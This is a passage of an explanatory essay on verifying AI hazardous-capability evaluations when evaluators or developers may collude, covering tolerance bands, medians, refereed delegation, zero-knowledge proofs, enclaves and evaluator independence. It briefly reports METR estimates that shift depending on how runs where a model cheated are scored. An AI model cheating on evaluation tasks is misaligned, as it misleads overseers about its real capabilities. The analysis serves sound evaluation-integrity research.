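Grading adds further differences. In the other part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Seah and colleagues compared two models' verdicts on the agents' transcripts in nine languages with those of human annotators. One model disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient than the humans. Some agents passed after starting to carry out a malicious request and then pausing to ask a question, which the humans counted as partial compliance. But the humans also disagreed with one another about some transcripts, so their verdicts are an imperfect standard for judging the models.

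Narrower questions make agreement much easier to reach. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a later joint test by the Singaporean and Korean institutes, in which a model answered yes-or-no questions about each run, such as whether any email disclosed a password-like key. In Singapore's runs, the model agreed with human reviewers on 99.3% of these questions but on only 91.7% of whole runs, because one disputed answer can change a run's result.

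This joint test also resembles the case of two evaluators who must agree on a score. The institutes used the same 12 scenarios, three models and judge, and each ran every scenario ten times per model. But each built its own testing software. In Singapore's, a model playing the user talked directly to the agent, while in Korea's the agent had to call a tool to ask the user anything. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent did everything correctly and leaked nothing.

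| Scenarios written by | Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Baek and colleagues conclude that scores are hard to reproduce with independently built software. The table is more encouraging, since five of the six pairs differ by less than 5 points. The sixth pair differs by 23 points. With 60 runs on each side, chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one comparison out of 100, so the software probably contributed. Two honest evaluators would have disagreed about Model B without either making an obvious mistake.

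### Disagreements about the rules

Some disagreements come from how evaluators count runs rather than from noise. Singapore's institute excluded 17 runs that hit its step limit, while Korea's had no such runs. Model C succeeded in 10 of the 52 runs that Singapore counted on the Korean scenarios, or 19.2%. Counting the 8 excluded runs as failures would have lowered its score to 16.7%.

Scoring rules can greatly change a result. In June 2026, METR published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. The estimates were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. The estimate is higher when cheated runs count as successes than when they count as failures. METR does not consider the figures robust,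 but they show that three honest evaluators with the same transcripts could have reported numbers more than twentyfold apart.

The ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents tasks to a model and passes back its moves, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation uses the lower score to compare the model with others. The higher score might be more relevant for a test of hazardous capabilities, because it is closer to what the system can do with good support.

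No voting rule can settle such cases, and an average of 62.7% and 99.9% would not describe the result from either harness. The evaluators have to agree on the harness, the exclusions and the treatment of cheating before the test, and these choices have to be included in the evaluation record. If the evaluators wait until after the test to agree, the developer can argue for whichever rule gives the score it wants.

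Sharing grading software is one way to set the rules in advance. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DEP*, observe that most benchmarks leave users to write their own scripts, which makes results inconsistent. Their protocol puts each benchmark's answers and scoring code on a server, so everyone who uses the server gets the same grading. They call the protocol decentralised because each benchmark can have its own server. But if the server is remote, whoever runs it grades every evaluator's answers and could falsify all the scores alone.

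### Tolerance bands

Once evaluators use the same rules, the simplest way to allow for noise is a tolerance band. An evaluator signs a record if its own score is within a set distance of the recorded score.

To see how wide the band must be, suppose the system's true success rate is 22% and each evaluator draws its own 500 tasks. A single score then has a standard deviation of √(0.22 × 0.78 / 500), or 1.85 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.85 = 2.62 points, so two honest scores differ by at most 1.96 × 2.62, or about 5 points, 95% of the time. A narrower band would often stop honest evaluators from agreeing.

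A 5-point band easily stops the developer from passing off 31% as 12%, but it doesn't protect the verdict when the true rate is close to the limit. If the limit is 20% and the true rate is 22%, one colluder can propose a record of 19%. An honest evaluator will sign it whenever its own score is 24% or lower, which happens about 87% of the time. Under the 5-of-7 rule, the colluder needs four signatures from the six honest evaluators and gets them in about 97% of tests. This forgery therefore takes one colluder instead of five, even though every honest evaluator follows the rule.

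If all the evaluators use the same 500 tasks, the band can be narrower. For example, the system might always solve 80 of the tasks, solve another 60 half the time, and never solve the rest. It would still average 22%, but only the 60 unreliable tasks would vary between runs, so two honest scores would be within about 2 points of each other 95% of the time. A narrower band shrinks the range of true rates at which one colluder can change the verdict, but doesn't eliminate it. With a 2-point band, that range is 20% to about 22%, instead of 20% to 25%.

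A regulator can also move the pass mark. With a 5-point band, it could treat a record as safely under the limit only if the score is 15% or less. This would largely close the gap, but an honest developer whose system really does score 17% would not pass.

### Why more re-runs do not fix a loose band

Repeating the test does not necessarily expose a false score inside the band. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, tested a similar use of repetition on the outputs of an AI pipeline, a chain of steps that may include a language model, a search tool and other software. The party that runs the pipeline publishes hashes of its inputs, its outputs and the rule for comparing outputs. Anyone who doubts an output can run the step again *k* times on the same input. The doubter measures how far the claimed output is from each new one, and accepts the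 claim if the median distance is no larger than a fixed threshold. There is no quorum, so two doubters may reach different verdicts.

In the experiment, a language model answered questions from a public benchmark. A second model, which compares the meaning of texts, computed the distance between each pair of answers. Alimoğlu chose the threshold, 0.608, using 15 questions with three answers each, then applied it to 15 other questions. It accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers to the same question and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions.

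These low error rates were measured on forgeries that were very easy to detect. When a forger instead gave a confident false answer to the right question, the test accepted 26 of 29 forgeries with one re-run and 27 of 29 with five. One accepted answer reversed the order and dates of two American Civil War battles. Its distance from a correct answer was only 0.115, because both texts were about the same battles. Honest answers were typically 0.088 apart, so the threshold was about seven times larger than it needed to be for a typical question.

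Extra runs measure the gap between a claimed score and the true rate more precisely, but they don't make it larger. If the true rate is 22% and the claim is 19%, a single honest re-run falls within 5 points of the claim, and so leads to acceptance, 87% of the time. Using the median of seven re-runs raises the acceptance rate to more than 99%, because the median tends to be closer to 22%, which is only 3 points from the claim.

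A threshold that adapts to each question worked better. Alimoğlu accepted a claim only if its median distance from the re-runs was at most the average distance between re-runs plus one standard deviation of those distances. With five re-runs, this rule caught 19 of the 29 false answers and rejected none of the 15 honest ones. The best fixed threshold that also rejected no honest answers caught 9. The adaptive rule caught 11 of 15 forgeries by an attacker who knew the rule and picked its answers to pass, while the original threshold caught none. The attacker could only guess the new threshold, because it depended on re-runs done after the claim was fixed.

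With three re-runs, however, the adaptive rule rejected 3 of the 15 honest answers. Fifteen answers is also a small sample for a claim of no false accusations, and the pipeline was artificial and ran on a single machine. Alimoğlu presents the rule as a measurement, and the published commitments still use the fixed threshold.

An overlooked setting can also make honest answers differ widely. In an early version of the experiment, the language model's software picked up settings from the machine it ran on, and two honest answers to one question came out 0.95 apart. Fixing the instructions reduced the share of honest pairs the test rejected from 15.6% to 2.2%.

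### Taking the median

A tolerance band lets a colluder propose the number that everyone else signs. It is safer to have every evaluator submit a score and then compute the published score from all of them.

Averaging the scores is a poor way to reach agreement. Suppose four honest evaluators report 30.2%, 30.8%, 31.4% and 32.0%, and three colluders report 12%. The average is 22.9%, a score that nobody obtained. If the colluders report 0% instead, the average falls to 17.8%, which is below the limit, so three colluders are enough to forge a passing result.

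In order, the scores are 12, 12, 12, 30.2, 30.8, 31.4 and 32.0, so the median, or middle score, is 30.2%. It would still be 30.2% if the three colluders reported 0%. If a fourth colluder replaces one of the honest evaluators, the median becomes 12%. With seven evaluators, therefore, four must collude to forge any score they like. This matches the 2f + 1 rule for a common list, provided that the evaluators submit their scores by commit-reveal.

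Without a common list, colluders can send different scores to different evaluators, who then compute different medians. Danny Dolev, Nancy Lynch, Shlomit Pinter, Eugene Stark and William Weihl studied this problem in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1986). They require only that the honest parties' final values be within a chosen distance of one another and within the range of those parties' starting values.

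The method works in rounds. With seven evaluators, two of them colluding, each evaluator sends its score to all the others, discards the two highest and two lowest of the seven, and takes the midpoint between the highest and lowest of the remaining three as its new score. The colluders can't push an honest evaluator's score outside the honest range, because any score of theirs that survives the trimming lies between two honest scores. Each round at least halves the gap between the highest and lowest honest scores. If those scores start 1.8 points apart, they are within about 0.11 points after four rounds.

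This takes 3f + 1 evaluators to tolerate f colluders if messages arrive on time. If messages may be arbitrarily late, the 1986 method takes 5f + 1, or eleven evaluators for two colluders, because nobody can wait for everyone's score. Late scores are also a danger when there is a common list. If two of the four honest evaluators in the example miss the deadline and the organiser takes the median of the five scores that arrived, the three colluders decide the result.

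Both methods guarantee only that the result falls within the honest range. In the example, the three colluders still moved the median from the middle of the honest scores to the lowest one. That shift changes the verdict when the true rate is 22%, but not when it is 31%.

The median of seven scores is at or below the limit exactly when at least four of them are. If the true rate is 22% and each evaluator draws its own tasks, an honest score is at or below the 20% limit about 15% of the time. The table shows how often the median wrongly clears the system when every colluder reports a score under the limit.

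| Colluders among seven evaluators | Chance that the median is 20% or lower |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 4.9% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 4 | 100% |

So three colluders, who could not forge a score of 12%, can still get a borderline system cleared about half the time. Giving every evaluator the same tasks makes this much less likely. In the earlier example with 60 unreliable tasks, an honest score is 20% or lower only about 0.7% of the time, and three colluders succeed in about 3% of tests.

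### InfiCoEvalChain: how much of the agreement is averaging

*InfiCoEvalChain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a working blockchain system that combines many of these ideas, and claims that it makes scores much more stable. Evaluators deposit tokens to take part. The system selects them by reputation, favouring those who have done fewer tasks and who differ from the evaluators it has already chosen. It divides the benchmark into overlapping parts of similar difficulty, so that several evaluators can run each task. Evaluators submit their scores by commit-reveal, and earn more the closer their scores are to the median.

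As described, the commit-reveal step lets a lazy evaluator copy a colleague's score. The hash covers only the score and a random string, so the evaluator could copy the colleague's hash from the public ledger, wait for the colleague to reveal the score and the string, and then reveal the same two values. Including the evaluator's identity in the hashed data would prevent this.

The main evidence comes from repeated tests in which Yang and colleagues ran each model ten times on one machine, with small changes of settings. The models' scores on the programming benchmark HumanEval had an average standard deviation of 1.67 points. The scores of the top ten models on the public leaderboard have a standard deviation of only 0.91 points, so a single run is weak evidence of how those models rank. With the decentralised system, the reported deviation between runs falls to 0.28 points.

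But the comparison is uneven, because each "decentralised" score is the average of ten results, while each "centralised" score comes from one run. Averaging ten independent results divides the standard deviation by √10, or about 3.16. A single evaluator who did this would reduce the standard deviation from 1.67 to 0.53 without a blockchain.

The detailed results are close to this prediction. For the five models in the main table, the decentralised deviations on HumanEval range from 0.30 to 0.95 and average 0.51. The reported 0.28 is lower than all five, and reducing 1.67 to 0.28 by averaging would take about 36 runs. The centralised deviations in the same table average 1.92, which averaging would reduce to 0.61. The variety of machines and settings therefore explains little of the difference between the centralised and decentralised deviations.

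That variety may have changed what the test measured. On LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, the model Qwen-3-14B averaged 54.71% on one machine and 43.45% in the decentralised tests. The decentralised scores were close to one another, with a standard deviation of only 0.48 points, despite averaging 11 points lower. The decentralised tests deliberately varied the temperature and other settings that affect how the model picks tokens, and some of these settings may have suited the model badly. Yang and colleagues do not explain the drop. In the hazardous-capability test, a drop of the same size would lower the system's score from 31% to just under the 20% limit without any colluders.

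The paper's estimate of how many participants a reliable test needs is also wrong. It uses the formula

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the margin of error and 1 − δ is the confidence level. For a margin of 0.04 and 80% confidence, Yang and colleagues give an answer of about 28. The correct value is ln(10) / (2 × 0.0016), or about 720. They seem to have forgotten to square 0.04, since ln(10) / (2 × 0.04) is 28.8. The larger number is less alarming than it looks, because the paper applies the formula to a pass-or-fail task, and one evaluator with 500 tasks already supplies 500 such results.

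Neither the experiments nor the appendices include a colluder, so the results don't show how well the system resists forgery. The system uses the median to set rewards, but the scores in the paper are averages, which a few colluders can easily lower.

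## When one honest verifier or a proof can replace a vote

Under all the agreement rules so far, enough colluders can outvote an honest evaluator, even one who can point to the exact mistake in the false result. If honest parties can repeat a computation exactly, they do not need a vote, because a third party can settle any disagreement by checking a tiny part of the work. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) shows how a client with little computing power can give a job to several servers and identify the correct answer as long as at least one is honest, a method called refereed delegation.

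### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose a computation has 1,024 steps. The computer's state after each step is the full contents of its memory. An honest evaluator and a colluder start from the same state but report different results because the colluder's calculation goes wrong at step 700.

Two parties disagree about the result of a 1,024-step computation. A referee asks both for a hash of their state after step 512. The hashes match, so the dispute must be in the second half. The hashes for step 768 differ, so it must lie between steps 512 and 768. The referee keeps halving the range by asking about steps 640, 704, 672, 688, 696, 700, 698 and 699. After ten queries in total, it has established that the parties agree on the state after step 699 but not after step 700. It then obtains the agreed state, checks it against the hash and runs step 700 to determine who was right.

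The colluder can't avoid detection by lying about the intermediate hashes, because a lie only changes which step the referee runs. Whatever the colluder answers, the two parties agree on the state at the start of the remaining stretch and disagree on the state at the end. The agreed state is always correct because the honest evaluator also reported it, so running the next step from there always produces the honest evaluator's answer.

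With seven evaluators, the referee can take two that disagree, eliminate the loser, and repeat until the rest agree. The honest evaluator never loses, so forging a result takes all seven evaluators, compared with five under the 5-of-7 rule. Colluders can't block the result by staying silent if the referee rules against anyone who misses a deadline, but an honest evaluator whose reply arrives late would then lose too. A corrupt referee can forge a result with only one colluding evaluator by declaring that evaluator's false result the winner.

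Canetti and colleagues built a prototype called Quin for ordinary Windows programs. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), also gives a one-round protocol for computations that split easily into parallel parts.

### What a closed model rules out

Refereed delegation depends on four conditions:

- Honest parties get exactly the same result when they repeat the computation.
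- They have the program and all its inputs, which for an AI model means the weights, the prompts and any random numbers.
- At least one honest party checks the result before the deadline for objections.
- The referee runs the disputed step correctly and rules accordingly.

A closed model, which outsiders can reach only through the developer's endpoint, fails the first two. Its answers can vary with the server's load, and outsiders can't repeat the calculation because they don't have the weights. Evaluators who disagree about an answer also have no intermediate states to compare.

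The other two conditions are also harder to meet. An honest evaluator has to object before the developer replaces the model behind the endpoint. The referee would need some of the developer's weights to run a disputed step, so the developer would have to trust it, and the public could not repeat the check.

A referee can still settle disputes over grading. Suppose the developer signs every answer its endpoint returns, and all the evaluators grade the same 500 signed answers with the same script. Each evaluator commits to a running total of passes. If an honest evaluator ends at 155 and a colluder at 60, a binary search finds the first task where their totals differ in at most nine steps (2^9 = 512). The referee then grades that one answer. A single honest evaluator can therefore defeat six who falsify the grades. But if the answers came from a weakened copy of the system, the honest evaluator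 will win every dispute and confirm the false score of 12%.

### Verde: making the computation repeatable

Evaluators who hold the weights can apply refereed delegation to the model itself. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to training and running neural networks. The parties send the referee a batch of hashes in each round instead of halving the disputed stretch, because hashes are small. With 32 hashes per round, a dispute over 1,024 steps takes two rounds instead of ten. The parties save only occasional states and recompute the disputed stretch in more detail when asked. With 20 saved states per round, they recompute less than 6% of the work (1/20 + 1/400 + …).

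Once the parties have found the disputed step of training or inference (running a finished model), they narrow the dispute to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication. Each party commits to its list of operations with a Merkle tree, which hashes each item and then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until a single hash, the root, covers them all. A party can later disclose one operation and use a handful of hashes to prove that it was on the list.

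Each item on the list names an operation and gives the hashes of its inputs and outputs. If the parties disagree about which operation comes next, the referee consults the model's design. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to the stored weight or earlier operation it came from. The referee has to calculate something only if they disagree about an output. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model.

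All this requires honest parties to get identical results on different chips, even though rounding depends on the order of additions. Verde's software library, RepOps, fixes that order. Each number in a matrix product is a long sum. RepOps can compute many of these sums at once, but it always adds the terms within each sum in the same order.

This makes the chip less efficient. Inference took 98% longer for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and between 58% and 218% longer for a smaller one, depending on the chip. The paper's introduction gives an overhead below 30% for large matrix multiplications, but the detailed measurements show about 35% on one chip and 60% to 70% on another. Still, if seven evaluators planned to run the test anyway, their computing bills would roughly double.

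RepOps has only been shown to work when each party uses a single graphics chip and 32-bit numbers. The largest models need many chips, and developers commonly run models with fewer bits per number to save memory. The evaluators might therefore be testing a slightly different version from the one customers use.

### VeriLLM: checking a sample of the work

Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, propose a faster check for networks in which strangers' computers run language models. One machine, the "inferencer", generates the answer, and several randomly chosen "verifiers" check it. The inferencer has to produce the tokens one by one, because each depends on those before it. A verifier already has the whole answer, so it can process all the tokens in parallel, which takes much less time.

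The check uses the model's hidden states, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token. The procedure, called commit-then-sample, works as follows:

1. The inferencer commits to its hidden states with Merkle roots.
2. Each verifier recomputes the hidden states and publishes the root of its own values for the last token.
3. The verifiers receive the inferencer's values, compare them with their own, and commit to a verdict of yes or no.
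4. A random draw selects some positions, and the verifiers reveal their verdicts and disclose their values there.
5. A program on a blockchain checks the disclosed values against the roots and compares them with the inferencer's, allowing for small rounding differences.

A verifier that skipped the work has no correct values to disclose. If a share α of its values is wrong, the chance that a check of *n* random positions finds none of the wrong values is at most (1 − α)^*n*. With 10% wrong and 44 positions checked, this bound is about 1%. But a verifier that colludes with the inferencer can copy the inferencer's values beforehand and pass every check.

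The draw can also be manipulated. In the security analysis, the positions come from a hash of all the published roots, so whoever publishes last can work out the positions for any root it might choose. This contradicts the paper's claim that nobody can predict the positions when committing. If 10% of the last publisher's values are wrong, it can make tiny changes to one value until the 44 positions miss all the wrong ones, which takes about 100 attempts on average. In another part of the paper, the network's scheduler makes the draw with a secret key, so the trick would require the scheduler's help. A public randomness beacon, like the one in PeerBench, would prevent this manipulation if the beacon's number appeared only after the last commitment.

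#### How many honest verifiers it needs

The abstract claims that VeriLLM is secure if just one verifier is honest. A later version of the paper instead assumes that most verifiers in the whole network are honest, though it still repeats the older claim in places. Wang and colleagues seem to need this much stronger assumption because the blockchain program accepts an answer when a majority of the small committee approves it. An inferencer can appeal a rejection to a larger committee, but this does not help when a corrupt committee approves a false answer.

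The honest minority's remaining option is to submit a cryptographic proof of the error, which would let one honest verifier overrule the rest. However, Wang and colleagues say these proofs take orders of magnitude more computation than running the model, so the claimed overhead of about 1% of inference cannot include them.

The 1% figure is doubtful even without the proofs. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer, Wang and colleagues report that verification overhead averaged 0.78% of inference time. But their detailed timings show 1,278 milliseconds for inference and 33 for the verifiers' parallel computation, or 2.6%. Publishing the commitments and disclosures took another 15 milliseconds. The saving also depends on the length of the answer. If a long prompt leads to a one-word answer, the verifier does almost as much work as the inferencer.

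### Proofs that anyone can check

Refereed delegation and VeriLLM both need an honest party who can rerun the model. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using zkSNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that anyone can check without contacting the prover. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Here the private information is the model's weights, and the statement is that the weights with a given published hash produce a given answer to a given question.

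Software translates the model's calculations into a form suitable for proofs. The developer then runs the test as usual and generates a proof for each answer. If it publishes these proofs, anyone can recalculate the score, but the answers become public too. Or it can publish only a single proof that the individual proofs are valid and that the answers earn a certain score. This would suit a hazardous-capability test, where the answers might be dangerous.

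If the proof covers the grading, the developer in the example cannot prove a score of 60 for weights that solved 155 tasks. No evaluator has to be honest, because every reader can check the proof. But the developer has to see the tasks to run them, so it could train a copy of the model to fail them and then prove that copy's score. To prevent this, it should publish the hash of its weights before it receives the tasks.

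#### What the proofs cost now

South and colleagues demonstrated the method only on small models, and in their system a language model needs a separate proof for every token. Generating proofs for larger models has since become practical, though it is still slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one inference by Llama-2-7B and 2.4 seconds to check the proof.

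*Sable* (2026) compares newer systems by the time they take per parameter and token, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second).

| System | Model | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Zero-knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | 30.2 | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.48 to 0.75 | No |
| FlashProve | A large mixture of experts | 0.56 | Yes |

A mixture of experts uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the FlashProve figure includes only those. Part of the improvement over zkLLM comes from faster chips. Sable's proofs show that the calculation was correct but do not guarantee that the weights stay secret, so a developer with a closed model might prefer FlashProve.

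At Sable's rate, proving the output of a model with 32 billion parameters takes 15 to 24 milliseconds per token. If each of the 500 tasks takes 10,000 tokens (an assumed figure), proving the whole test would take 21 to 33 hours on one graphics chip, compared with about 56 days at zkLLM's rate. The true time would probably be longer, because long transcripts take more time per token. In early 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. The newer figures suggest this estimate is out of date, although a proof still takes far more computation than a second run.

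Proving only part of the calculation also saves time. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a sample of a model's layers, the stages each token passes through, and reaches models as large as Llama-2-70B, though the 70B result comes from a single run. As an illustration, if a false answer involves changing only one layer in 80 and each check samples eight layers, a single check would catch it 10% of the time. But the developer has to falsify 95 answers, and the chance that all 95 go undetected is 0.9^95, or about 1 in 22,000.

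The lighter protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to all of a model's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, and a client can check a proof in about 12 milliseconds. However, the proof discloses only the values along one path through the network, so it can miss an error elsewhere. Some published speeds are projections. For example, *NanoZK* (2026) measured proofs of complete blocks only up to a width of 128 and extrapolated to the size of GPT-2, which is small by current standards.

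#### What the proofs leave open

Some proof systems also depend on a trusted party during setup. They use public parameters computed from a secret number, and anyone who keeps that number can forge proofs. *Seal, Then Sample* uses such a system with parameters generated locally for testing, so a real deployment would need a safer way to produce them.

A valid proof also cannot show that the test was a good one, or that the tested model is the one the developer sells.

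South and colleagues offer customers a partial check on the deployed model. A customer can pick one of its replies and challenge the developer to prove that the tested weights produced it. If a different model produced the reply, the developer usually cannot do this, unless the tested weights would have given the same reply. Each challenge covers only one reply, so customers have to keep issuing challenges.

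### Attestable Audits: trusting the hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer designed so that not even the machine's owner can read or change what happens inside. The hardware signs an attestation, which is a statement of which software it loaded. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to test a model when the developer will not share the weights and the auditor will not share the tasks.

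The enclave starts from a public software image and generates an encryption key. The developer and the auditor check its attestation, then encrypt the weights and the tasks so that only the enclave can read them. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the tasks. The developer never sees the tasks, which is an advantage over a proof that the developer generates itself.

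Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They report that it costs 21.7 times as much as running the model on a graphics chip, but their table lists $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics chip, a factor of 48. The factor of 21.7 matches the $2.61 cost of using an ordinary processor without an enclave. They expect graphics chips that support enclaves to reduce the overhead to as little as a factor of five.

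The model also had to be compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit into the enclave's memory. It scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. The protocol can certify that the model is a compressed copy of the original, but not that the two are equally capable. In a test for hazardous capabilities, any ability lost to compression would benefit the developer by making the original model seem less dangerous than it is.

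#### Trust moves to the chip maker

One party can again forge a result alone, because anyone with the hardware vendor's signing key can sign a false attestation. Physical security matters too, especially if the developer owns the machine. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that infer secrets from patterns in encrypted memory, disrupt protected programs with malicious interrupts, or make two memory addresses lead to the same place. Researchers published the last of these in 2025. Vendors can fix some weaknesses and revoke trust in vulnerable versions, but an attestation signed before anyone discovered the weakness may already have misled readers.

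If the test ran on enclaves from three vendors and readers required matching results, an attacker would have to compromise all three enclaves to forge the result. But each enclave would hold the weights and the tasks, so an attacker could steal both by breaking any one of them.

Like a proof, an attestation doesn't show whether the test was sound. It also covers only the model that was run in the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues add an optional step in which customers' requests also go to an enclave, which confirms that the audited model wrote each reply. The developer would then have to run its whole service in enclaves.

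### Two rivals who each recompute

Rival governments are unlikely to trust the same chip maker. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a system for monitoring an AI agreement between such rivals. It cites research showing that an attacker can sabotage a chip during manufacture without changing its visible layout. Arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

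Each side therefore uses equipment it trusts. Devices on the network cables of one country's data centre record hashes of the traffic, and the other country receives only the hashes. Later, that country can pick some hashes at random and demand a check. The data centre's owner then feeds the original data into a sealed room on its site, which contains computers from both sides. Each computer checks the data against the hashes and repeats the AI computation. If the computers agree, a minimal result leaves the room; otherwise, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

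Neither side has to count votes, because neither accepts a result that its own computer has not confirmed. To deceive the inspecting country, an attacker must compromise that country's equipment, however many other computers confirm the false result. Cankaya recommends at least three sets of equipment, the third from an outside party. All of them must agree, so any one can block a result. A malicious computer could disagree on purpose to leak one bit of secret information, so Cankaya wants the two sides to set a maximum rate for such disagreements.

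Even trusted equipment may depend on fast AI chips that are too complex to secure fully. Cankaya suggests having a small, simple device control the fast chip and give it the computation's inputs but not the claimed result, so that the chip cannot simply repeat that result. The small device then compares the chip's output with the claimed result.

The same arrangement could work for the hazardous-capability test. A regulator could bring its own computer to the developer's site, and both sides would run the 500 tasks on the same weights. If the developer's machine reported 60 solved tasks and the regulator's reported 155, no result would come out. The two computations would have to match exactly, as in Verde, because otherwise the developer could blame any difference on rounding. Cankaya warns that a mismatch does not show whether someone cheated or a machine malfunctioned, and leaves the parties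 to decide how to investigate it. Refereed delegation could help by finding the operation where the two computations diverged.

The public cannot see inside the sealed room, so it still has to trust that the two sides are not colluding. That trust is easier to justify when the two sides are hostile governments than when they are a developer and an auditor who depends on that developer for future contracts.

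## How independent the evaluators really are

The protection from a 5-of-7 rule depends on how many separate things an attacker has to corrupt to get five signatures. Two evaluators count as two only if no single step would make both sign a false score. They count as fewer than two if one person owns both, if one client can ruin both, if both use the same faulty program, or if both get their data from a source that the attacker controls.

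If a single step compromises *m* of the seven evaluators, the attacker needs only 5 − *m* of the others to forge a record. For example, two more must collude if *m* is three, and no others are needed if *m* is five or more.

### One owner under several names

Where anyone can register as an evaluator, one person can register as several. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) how hard this is to prevent when the members of a network know one another only through messages. His model favors the honest members by assuming that every message arrives on time and that everyone can use digital signatures.

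Even so, with no authority to match names to real parties, the only way to prove that two names belong to different parties is to set them a task that one party could not do alone. For example, the network could send every name a difficult computing puzzle at the same time, with a short deadline. An attacker with seven times the computing power of the weakest permitted member can still solve seven puzzles and keep seven names. If the puzzles go out at different times, an attacker with one slow computer can solve them one after another and collect any number of names.

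Recommendations do not solve the problem. If a register admits any evaluator whom two members recommend, two colluders can admit an unlimited number of invented evaluators. Douceur also proves that one attacker with an ordinary computer can cheat a stricter register if its members check newcomers at different times. For example, if there are 12 honest members and a newcomer needs four recommendations, the attacker can register three names by satisfying four different members under each.

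Running the hazardous-capability test doesn't prove that evaluators are separate either. One owner using five names can run the test once, or not at all, and sign the same false score five times. Varying the scores slightly would make them look more natural.

The usual remedy is an authority that checks identities, as in PeerBench. But a corrupt authority could invent five evaluators and forge a record alone, so its register of evaluators needs outside checks. Douceur warns that designers often rely on such an authority without noticing, for instance when they identify computers by centrally assigned addresses. A company register has a similar limitation, because two testing firms can be registered as separate companies and still have the same owner.

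The risk that one party poses as several evaluators is small for seven well-known institutes and much larger for open networks such as InfiCoEvalChain, which evaluators join by depositing tokens. Weighting votes by deposit removes the advantage of extra accounts, but it gives control to whoever deposits the most. A deposit split across seven accounts carries the same total weight as it would in one.

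### One client behind several evaluators

Seven separately owned firms can still all be paid by the developer whose system they test. Each then has the same reason to avoid a result that would lose it the next contract. They may all favor the developer without communicating, so an investigator looking for a conspiracy will not find one. A field experiment with environmental auditors in India found that payment does affect what auditors report.

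Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This leaves open who should pay them instead. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC story from October 2026, quotes the Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who thinks evaluators still lack a viable business model. If all developers paid into a shared fund, evaluators would still have a single source of money, but no one developer could threaten to withdraw it.

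Personal ties are harder to address in a contract. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with staff from AI labs. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to step aside. Gyges also objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. None of this shows that METR has softened a finding, and METR volunteered the information. But it suggests that two evaluators from the same social circle should count as somewhat less than two independent parties.

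### Separate teams that make the same mistakes

Evaluators with separate owners and funding can still make the same mistakes. Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams independently write the same program and the system uses the majority output. The method assumes that the programs fail independently, which would make the majority output almost always correct.

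*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the same specification and told them not to discuss it. Each student wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared 241 outputs per test with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

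Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas independent programs with the same failure rates would have done so on fewer than 130. At least five failed together on 119 tests. If the failures had been independent, the chance of even one such test in the million would have been about 1 in 700,000.

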